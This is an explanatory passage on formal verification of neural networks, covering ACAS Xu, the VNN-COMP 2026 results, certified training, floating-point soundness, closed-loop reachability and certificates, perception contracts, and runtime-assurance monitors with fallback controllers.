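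The difficulty of a proof depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the number of parameters. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The rewritten network has the same properties, but they are harder to prove.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Much of this work goes back to Reluplex, a verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear programming. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects the violations one at a time and splits a neuron into its two cases only if the corrections keep failing, so many neurons never need splitting.

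Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the distance between the two aircraft, their directions and their speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A separate network covers each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

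Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One, which they proved for the networks they checked, is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another is that when the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network either continues that advice or advises "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found a counterexample. This gave engineers a specific case to examine, though they still had to judge whether that encounter could happen and whether the advice would do harm.

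The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues still use the networks as a benchmark, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, and α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds to prove that a property holds. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

ACAS Xu suits this method unusually well. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers.

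### The 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu queries form one of 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, a competition for verifiers that has been held annually since 2020. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect result and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100, and they run all the verifiers on rented machines that cost the same.

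| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94 percent. That figure slightly overstates the field's abilities, because nearly a third of the queries concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 91 percent of the rest. Nearly all of the 209 unsolved queries concern image networks.

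SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds, without splitting. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. Most violations in these benchmarks are therefore easy to find, and branch and bound is needed mainly to prove that no violation exists.

Vibecheck is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from instructions in ordinary language. It combines several known methods with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. Vibecheck solved 3,108 queries, while nnenum, an older verifier of Bak's that they also entered, solved 1,378. However, nnenum ran without a GPU and took part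 in only 13 benchmarks. Wehbe and Bak both knew the field well, so the result doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The queries allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries. Yet it proved only 123 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers contain products and other functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The VGG-16 benchmark also had far fewer queries and kept the easy ones, which the designers of the transformer benchmark removed from theirs.

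α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, solving 2,575 queries and finishing ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track that year had seven tools and 16 benchmarks, compared with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in 2026, so the rise in solved queries is weak evidence of progress. Both reports suggest adding benchmarks designed for year-to-year comparison.

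### Networks trained for verification

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify instead of building a better verifier. Ordinary training reduces the error on the training images, and certified training also reduces an upper bound, often calculated by interval arithmetic, on the error anywhere in a small region around each image. This favours weights for which even bounds that take little computation are fairly tight.

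Researchers report the result as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a stated radius alters the answer. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six such networks for a 2026 competition benchmark. One classifies CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a standard accuracy of 83.54 percent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, a network of the same design reaches 57.19 percent standard and 35.49 percent certified accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 95 percent of CIFAR-10 correctly, so obtaining the guarantee greatly reduces standard accuracy.

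Training a network to be verifiable doesn't always make verification fast. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. The timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time.

Timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. A wider version of the first CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28 percent, but 14.33 percent of its queries timed out, compared with 6.58 percent for the narrower one. If every unresolved query were in fact safe, the wider network would reach 74.61 percent and the narrower one 72.62 percent. So the wider network may be more robust, but the verifier couldn't prove it in the time allowed.

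Kaulen picked 60 of these queries for the competition, giving extra weight to the slow ones and those that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

Suppose a verifier proves that the pedestrian detector gives the right answer for every image whose pixel values are all within 2/255 of those in a photograph. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person. If the pedestrian takes one step to the side, thousands of pixels change by far more than 2/255, and the proof no longer applies.

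Engineers try to prove that small pixel changes do not alter a network's output because they have no formula for "there is a pedestrian" that they could check instead. They rely on the photograph's label, reasonably assuming that an invisible change cannot remove a person from the picture. This method covers only images that are nearly identical to labelled ones. A certified accuracy of 66 percent is also an estimate from a sample of test images, so the limits of statistical testing apply to it.

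A failed query doesn't establish much about safety either. On the competition's traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 queries, and no tool proved any of the queries. Yet one of the networks correctly recognises 96.45 percent of German signs. A counterexample may require a particular change to thousands of pixels at once, which an attacker could produce but ordinary camera noise almost certainly would not.

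Some benchmarks describe more realistic changes. MetaRoom covers the images an indoor camera would take as it moves or turns, and the best tools proved 93 of 100 queries. However, the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees.

Another approach places a second network in front of the first to generate its input images. The verifier then works on a few meaningful inputs, such as the distance to a vehicle, instead of thousands of pixels. The competition has several benchmarks of this kind, including one for an aircraft-taxiing controller. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that these resemble images from the real camera.

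### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the computer running the network rounds them. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, note that even 0.1 has no exact representation in the usual formats. The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different answers on different machines.

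In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on the machine that produced them but not on the machine that checked them. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. More counterexamples counted as valid with the tolerance, and these contradicted more of the claimed proofs. Penalised answers rose from 55 to 437 for the tool SobolBox and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT.

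The 2026 organisers standardised the software that checks counterexamples and required each counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the near miss doesn't count against another tool's proof. These rules make the scoring repeatable, but they don't show what the network would do on another processor.

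Such differences hardly matter when a property holds by a wide margin. In the hand example, a rounding error of one in a million cannot push 0.5 above 0.6. But a verifier stops as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the property, so the bound may be very close to the limit, and rounding can affect the bound as well as the network's output. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but modern verifiers get much of their speed from GPUs.

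*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further and treats the network as C code, including its rounding. It introduces a benchmark of 912 verification problems and uses it to evaluate eight general software verifiers. The networks have at most 170,000 parameters, so matching the running program more closely greatly limits scale.

### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The 2026 competition's count of "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, combines two errors. A tool may report a proof when another tool has a valid counterexample, which is the dangerous error for safety. A tool may also report a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time but doesn't certify a bad network.

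Agate, an early version of a new tool, received the most penalties, 955. Its developer traced the poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so most of these penalties are probably of the harmless kind. NeuralSAT's 94 penalties came from two benchmarks, with 86 from the text classifiers. The winner's single penalty came from SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find.

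A low penalty count doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. On most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This seems more likely to be the result of a bug than a real advance, because ACT came tenth overall, had ten penalties on other benchmarks and proved only 35 queries on a CIFAR-100 benchmark where the winner proved 127. ACT still received full marks on the vision transformer benchmark, whose designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

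The best remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the hand example, the proof for positive x starts from three statements that a counterexample would have to satisfy: z = x − b, where b is the second neuron's output; b ≥ x − 0.5; and z > 0.6. The first two give z ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the third. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one. The verifier therefore has to supply only the list of splits and the weights for each case. A checker can then confirm the result by multiplication and addition, without relying on the search that found it.

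Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used a theorem prover to build such a checker for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. With a checker like this, it would matter much less whether a person or an AI model wrote the verifier. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, although its organisers call that a long-term goal. A checked proof doesn't show that the property was the right one, and it removes the rounding problem only if it describes the arithmetic that the car's computer actually performs.

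### Richer specifications

VNN-LIB, the competition's language for stating properties, has itself been a limitation. Its first version had no precise grammar, so each tool interpreted files slightly differently. It also could not describe a property that compares two runs of the same network, such as "the output never falls when this input rises". Designers sometimes built what the language could not express into the network itself. For example, a benchmark on electric power grids adds layers containing sines and cosines.

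*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes training a network for a property and verifying that property as two parallel pipelines, only one of which has a formal language. If engineers state the property separately for training and verification, the two versions can differ without anyone noticing.

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear formulas and properties that involve several networks. Every benchmark in the competition's main track is now available in this format. One of the new benchmarks in the second track tests monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples for all 50 of its queries.

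A more ambitious plan is to state and prove properties inside a general theorem prover, which could connect a fact about the network to facts about the aircraft. In slides on this work, Daggitt (2026) explains that the obvious approach, writing the network down in the prover, fails for two reasons. Even networks that practitioners call small have tens of millions of parameters, which can crash the prover, and PyTorch, which many people use to build networks, has over 3,500 types of operation.

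### The distance to foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers on which the winning verifier left 77 of 200 queries unsolved. Those transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers kept them small to make verification feasible.

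Memory is one obstacle. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al.) divides a network into parts and gives each part a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The verifier can then work on one part at a time. On 140 properties of seven networks, this method verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers. The proof fails if the contracts are too loose, so the method refines them repeatedly. A sevenfold gain is still small compared with a factor of a thousand or two million.

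The competition's text benchmark shows how researchers currently work around large models. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A network with a single hidden layer then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier checks only this last network, not the language model, for every point in a box that contains several rephrasings of one sentence. The leading tools proved 418 of the 1,080 queries and found counterexamples for the other 662, although the designers had trained the networks to resist such changes. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box.

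## Mathematical proof about the whole control loop

A verifier can prove that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, yet the two aircraft could still collide. If the network advised a left turn, a right turn a second later and then left again, each advisory could satisfy that property while the aircraft flew almost straight. Whether the aircraft collide depends on what the network advises from each new position and how quickly the pilot responds.

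A proof about a network covers one use of it, but a vehicle uses its network repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. Engineers therefore also want proofs about the closed loop of network, vehicle and surroundings.

### Stating the problem

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a small example. One car follows another, the front car suddenly slows down, and a neural network controls the rear car's acceleration. The problem has six parts:

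- The state is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, here the position, speed and acceleration of each car.
- The dynamics are equations for how the state changes, including the effect of air drag.
- The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Ten times a second, it sets the rear car's acceleration from its speed, the gap, the difference in speed and two settings.
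- The initial set contains every starting state the proof must cover. The gap is between 79 and 100 metres, and each car's speed lies in a range only 0.2 metres per second wide.
- The unsafe set contains every state in which the gap is shorter than 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, that makes 52 metres.
- The time horizon is 5 seconds.

The task is to show that no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set within the time horizon.

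### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes all the states the system could be in at each step. A verification tool bounds the network's output for every state in the initial set, using bound propagation, as in proofs about single networks. It then applies the dynamics to get the set of possible next states, and repeats this until the time horizon. For a system that moves continuously, it must also cover the motion between steps. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe up to that horizon.

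The exact sets soon become too complicated to compute, so tools enclose each one in a simpler, slightly larger shape. With this over-approximation, the analysis can't miss a real danger, but it can report a false one. The excess can also grow, because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set.

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step a network moves it halfway back to the centre. (Real cars can't slide sideways, but this keeps the arithmetic short.) The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and any distance over 1.5 metres is unsafe. The car stays safe because each step halves its distance from the centre, so it is within 0.5 metres after one step and 0.25 metres after two.

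Interval arithmetic misses this because it adds the full range of positions, −1 to 1, to the full range of corrections, −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. That range includes a car at the right edge moving further right, which this controller never causes. The second step gives 2.25 metres, which is already unsafe, and the tenth gives 58 metres, when the true distance is about a millimetre.

Better tools keep track of how the correction depends on the position. If the verifier proves that the network's correction is always within 0.01 metres of −0.5x, the new distance is at most half the old one plus 0.01 metres. The bound shrinks from 1 metre to 0.51, then 0.265, and levels off at 0.02. Every step still adds an error, but the controller halves the errors from earlier steps. In a system that magnifies small deviations, even a tight bound can grow, and the tool may have to split the initial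 set into small pieces and analyse each one separately.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time. A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property of the system for all future times, without computing trajectories.

A barrier certificate B proves that the system never becomes unsafe. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
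2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B(x) ≤ 0 at the next step.

The system starts where B is at most zero and cannot leave that region, and every unsafe state lies outside it. In continuous time, the third condition can instead be that B never increases along a trajectory. For the car in its lane, B(x) = |x| − 1 works because a car within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.51 metres at the next step, even with the network's error of 0.01.

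A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that proves the system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step unless the system is already at the target. If V and the dynamics are continuous and the system starts in a bounded region where V is below some fixed level, the system converges to the target. V(x) = x² works for a perfect controller, since each step halves x and so divides x² by four. With the error of 0.01, V is certain to fall only while the car is more than 2 centimetres from the centre, so the proof cannot guarantee that the car gets any closer than that.

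Neither certificate replaces the other. A car with only a barrier certificate could drive along the edge of the safe region forever, and one with only a Lyapunov certificate could swing out of the lane before settling in the centre. The Lyapunov function V can also serve as a barrier, though, if the region where V is below some fixed level contains every starting state and no unsafe state.

Both kinds of certificate are much easier to check than to find. Engineers can train a second network to act as the certificate, but a verifier then has to prove the conditions for every state in the region, which is another network verification problem. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

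### What the competition tools can handle

The cruise control problem is one of 12 in ARCH-COMP 2026, a friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops with neural-network controllers. The organisers kept the same 12 problems from 2025. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part. The organisers run all the tools on the same hardware but do not rank them.

CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. It combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the vehicle, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the error. This preserves the link between position and correction that interval arithmetic lost. CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation. It then checks any violation it finds with reachability analysis, because numerical errors in the simulation could have caused it.

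The tools have become faster. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) shows that results improved that year and some tools ran up to ten times faster, including JuliaReach on TORA, the problem of steadying a cart on a spring. Sasaki and colleagues report further notable speed-ups for JuliaReach on some problems in 2026.

The problems are still small. In one, a network with 500 neurons has to steer a simple vehicle to a target within 10 seconds. The vehicle starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, and its initial heading and speed each vary by only 0.01. If the units are metres, covering a parking area 10 metres square would take 40,000 such squares for each narrow range of heading and speed.

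Another problem, VerticalCAS, places a system related to ACAS Xu in a closed control loop. Nine small networks advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend, and the aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose any of three accelerations, so the proof has to cover 59,049 possible sequences of choices for ten such advisories in a row.

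A tool may also prove something about a slightly different system from the one being tested. The current version of immrax models the controller as responding continuously, but the cruise controller in the benchmark updates every 0.1 seconds. A proof for the continuous version may not hold for the benchmark, because a car that holds an old command for a tenth of a second can drift further before it corrects.

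### The missing equation for the camera

All 12 problems give the network the state as numbers, but the pedestrian brake gets a camera image. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides a camera-based control loop into four stages. The camera turns the state and surroundings into an image, a network estimates the state from the image, a controller chooses an action, and the dynamics determine the next state.

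Engineers can usually write equations for the last two stages, and a trained network is already a formula. But no one has an equation for the first stage, which produces the image, because the image also depends on the angle of the sun, worn paint, rain and dirt on the lens, none of which appear in the state. A simulator calculates images from a state, but its graphics software is far too complicated for a verifier to analyze, and it describes only the simulated world.

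One way to prove properties of a control loop that includes a camera is to replace the camera with a simpler model. Another is to leave out the images and bound the error in the network's estimate.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

The standard example of replacing the camera is the TaxiNet problem, in which a network uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline. The state has two variables: the crosstrack error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's).

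*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. The model takes the two state variables and two extra numbers that change the image without moving the aircraft. Connecting its output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs, whereas the controller alone takes the 128 brightness values in an image.

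*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes several simplifications that made the proof feasible. The researchers reduced the colour images from 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each, to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. For the proof, they then replaced the generator with a smaller, plainer network trained to imitate it. The combined network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, then two of eight.

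For each small region of states, the verifier bounds every steering command the combined network could give, whatever the values of the two extra numbers. Reachability analysis then follows the aircraft from region to region, which allowed the researchers to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The 2024 paper reduces the over-approximation by joining several control steps into one larger network, so the tool doesn't have to enclose the state in a new box after every step.

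The proof about generated images would extend to the real aircraft if, in every state, each real image led to a steering command within the range the verifier had computed for that state. This is a weaker requirement than matching every pixel, and engineers could test it by running the controller on real runway images and counting the commands that fall outside the range. But the test would give a statistical estimate, so the overall claim would no longer rest on proof alone.

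There is good reason to doubt that the requirement always holds. Two numbers can't independently represent shadows, skid marks, rain and a parked truck. If the training images contained no snow, the generator probably can't produce any. The smaller network may also approximate the first generator poorly for some inputs, and the first generator's images may differ from the camera's.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes or cables. Currents disturb the vehicle, and engineers only partly know its dynamics. The project verified networks that interpret the sonar, along with parts of the closed loop. It also recomputed reachable sets during the mission to account for uncertainty about the environment. The proof therefore depends less on a forecast of the currents, but the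 vehicle has to finish each calculation in time to use it.

### Contracts and the cost of many steps

The second approach gives each component a contract, like those for the parts of a divided network. Each contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, and a component satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The contract doesn't cover cases where the assumption fails.

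For the car in its lane, the perception contract could assume daylight and guarantee that the estimated position is within 0.5 metres of the true one. The control contract could assume an estimate that accurate and guarantee that a car within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre. The controller corrects half of the estimated distance from the centre. With a perfect estimate, the car would end up at most 0.5 metres from the centre, and an estimation error of up to 0.5 metres adds at most 0.25. The new distance is therefore at most 0.75 metres, which proves the control contract. The perception contract guarantees what the control contract assumes, so together they guarantee that the car stays in its lane in daylight.

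Engineers can also work backwards from the control proof to find how accurate the network must be. The proof holds for errors up to 1 metre, because half of 1 metre plus half of the error is then at most 1 metre. Researchers call this requirement on the network a perception contract. It concerns only the accuracy of a number, so it does not have to define what a lane or a pedestrian looks like.

No camera network meets such a bound every time, so the guarantee has to include a probability. Suppose the error exceeds 0.5 metres with probability at most 1 in 10,000 at each step. The probability of at least one such error is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps (the union bound), which over 200 steps is 200 × 1/10,000, or 2 percent. The car therefore stays within 1 metre of the centre for all 200 steps with probability at least 98 percent.

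The union bound holds whether or not the errors cluster. The probability of at least one error would be 1.98 percent if the errors were independent, and could be as low as 0.01 percent if they always occurred together in the same few drives. The bound also counts every large error as a failure, although many would do no harm.

At ten steps a second, though, 200 steps last only 20 seconds. An hour has 36,000 steps, and their probabilities add up to 3.6, which is useless as an upper bound because a probability can't exceed 1. To get below one failure per billion hours this way, the probability at each step would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion.

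By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate of excessive errors is below even 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent test images without one. These images must come from places the car reaches under its own controller. A human driver who stays near the centre would produce few images from the edge of the lane, where a large error matters most.

### Combining proofs with simulated tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence: a formal proof checked by the theorem prover Lean, simulated tests, or a stated assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. When the tool composes two contracts that hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, it uses the union bound to calculate that both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. It also multiplies their confidence levels, which requires the pieces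 of evidence to be independent.

The first example is an emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead by radar, laser and camera, and uses the median of the three measurements. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera system uses machine learning and has no guarantee. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, however wrong the camera is, because the median always lies between the radar and laser measurements or equals one of them.

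These favourable conditions make up 35 percent of the simulated situations. ScenicProver counts them as successes because the proof covers them, assuming the manufacturers' guarantees hold, and runs all its tests on the other 65 percent. If 90 percent of those tests succeeded, for example, the overall success rate would be 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9, or 93.5 percent. The method saves time only if the tool can determine from the starting situation which conditions apply, before it runs the simulation.

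With eight hours of testing, the combined method of Vin and colleagues showed with 99.8 percent confidence that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59 percent. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55 percent at the same confidence, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. More testing could never raise the combined method's bound above 99 percent, because Vin and colleagues assume only a 99 percent probability that the brakes slow the car as specified.

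The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Proofs and assumptions cover 53 percent of the situations. After eight hours, the lower bound on the probability of safe operation was 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent for testing alone. The upper bound on the failure probability was therefore 0.19 percent instead of 0.39 percent, a reduction of about half, as expected when the tool has to simulate only 47 percent of the cases.

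The team wrote the Lean proofs for the brake by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. In both cases, Lean checked the proofs against statements that ScenicProver had generated from the contracts.

Neither example tests a real perception network. The brake's simulated camera takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a small random error, and the drone's sensors work similarly. The examples therefore show that the method combines evidence correctly, but not that a learned detector would do well. The probabilities also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

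### Checking the model against new data

Peper and colleagues address part of that gap. Their method builds a model of the perception errors from data, uses it in a proof, and then checks whether the model still fits data from where the system is used.

They divide the possible states into small tiles. For each tile, they collect many estimates from the perception system and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each size of error. They combine these intervals with the known controller and dynamics to form an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with these ranges.

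The resulting guarantee about the system holds if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which is itself known only with some confidence. For example, there may be 95 percent confidence that the intervals contain the true probabilities, and if they do, the system succeeds with probability at least 90 percent.

To check whether the model still holds in one tile, Peper and colleagues count the new estimates in each error range, say 3, 7, 11 and 7 in four ranges and none in the others. They start from a prior that treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely, and update it with these counts. They then draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution. The share that falls inside the old intervals is their confidence that the model still holds in that tile.

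They tried this on a simulated agent that had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The model checker guaranteed a success probability of at least 58 percent, although the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs in the original conditions. Much of that difference comes from over-approximation. In a separate experiment, shrinking the tiles from 1.0 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6 to 69.5 percent, with no change to the agent.

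When conditions stayed the same, the check gave between 65 and 78 percent confidence in the model. When Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the estimates, the confidence fell to zero in all ten cases. That separates the two groups perfectly, but even the mildest error had already cut the success rate to about 50 percent. They left out milder shifts because they could not say whether those were outside the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check would detect a problem early.

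Another weakness is how they combine the tiles' confidence values. Their theorem applies to the most cautious method, which takes the lowest confidence of any tile. Tiles with few data points lower that value, so they use the median in their experiments instead. The median can stay high even if the model is wrong in almost half the tiles, and those might be the ones closest to the barrier.

In the second example, a network estimates a car's position from noisy images, and the car has to reach the top of a hill. The model checker guaranteed a 99.91 percent chance of success from two starting points. At both, however, the car was near the top and close to its maximum speed, so it needed only about three or four steps. Peper and colleagues say scale is the method's most obvious limitation, and the model of this car, with just two state variables, already had about 23,000 transitions.

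### The dispute over guarantees

The fullest case for pursuing proofs comes from a research programme called verified AI, which aims for AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. For a self-driving car, the programme's supporters would specify that the whole car keeps a minimum distance from every object, rather than try to define a pedestrian. They would then derive from this what the perception system has to deliver. They would also use software to find the weakest assumptions about the environment under which the proof holds, so that the car can check them as it drives.

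These researchers don't expect a proof to cover everything that could happen on a road. If other drivers may do anything physically possible, one of them can always cause a crash, so no car can be proved safe. They want models that use probabilities where data support them and allow any behaviour within limits elsewhere. Their research programme produced Scenic, the scenario description language that ScenicProver builds on.

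Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing work cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need, because learned components lack full specifications and their failures are too easy to find for anyone to claim that a network might be perfect. They also raise the usual objections about the scale of verification and the limits of testing. Many testing tools try to increase the number of neurons a test activates, but this number correlates only weakly with the faults the tests find.

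The objection that neural networks are too large to verify has weakened since 2023. Bensalem and colleagues put the limit for methods that compute approximate bounds at about 10,000 hidden neurons, but verifiers have since proved properties of VGG-16, which is far larger. Those properties concern small changes to labelled photographs, however, and the objections about specifications and unpredictable environments still apply.

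They propose a two-step method that analyses and tests the whole system first, then the learned component in detail. The aim is a statistical guarantee that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the probability of error is at most ε. Since they don't think a network can achieve this alone, they would pair it with a runtime monitor that compares each new input with recorded examples of good and bad behaviour and rejects inputs that resemble the bad examples. They acknowledge that a monitor could make the network perfectly safe by rejecting every input.

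This proposal is also incomplete. It estimates how often the monitor is right about inputs that resemble earlier ones and, separately, how often future inputs will resemble them, but Bensalem and colleagues leave the derivation that combines the two estimates to future work. Both estimates also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so a snowstorm could undermine this statistical guarantee as well as the taxiing proof.

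Supporters of verified AI accept that some environments will always lack a proof, and they too want checks during operation and a safe fallback. The two sides disagree mainly about where to put the effort. A proof about the loop is most useful when engineers can measure or monitor what it assumes, such as a limit on position error. It is much less useful when the main assumption is that a small generator can produce every image a camera might capture.

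## Checking a monitor and a fallback instead of the learned component

Engineers may be able to let an unverified network control a car if they verify two simpler parts, a runtime monitor that checks for danger as the car drives and a fallback controller that takes over when the monitor detects it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published this design in 2001 as the Simplex architecture, and many engineers now call the general approach runtime assurance. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the aim as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

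Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is unverified. A small verified program lets the fast sorter rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

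A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's monitor therefore checks only the state the command would lead to, and allows the command if the fallback could still recover from that state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

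### When to switch

The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system out of the unsafe set. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², but the brakes take half a second to respond. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch at least 50 metres before the obstacle.

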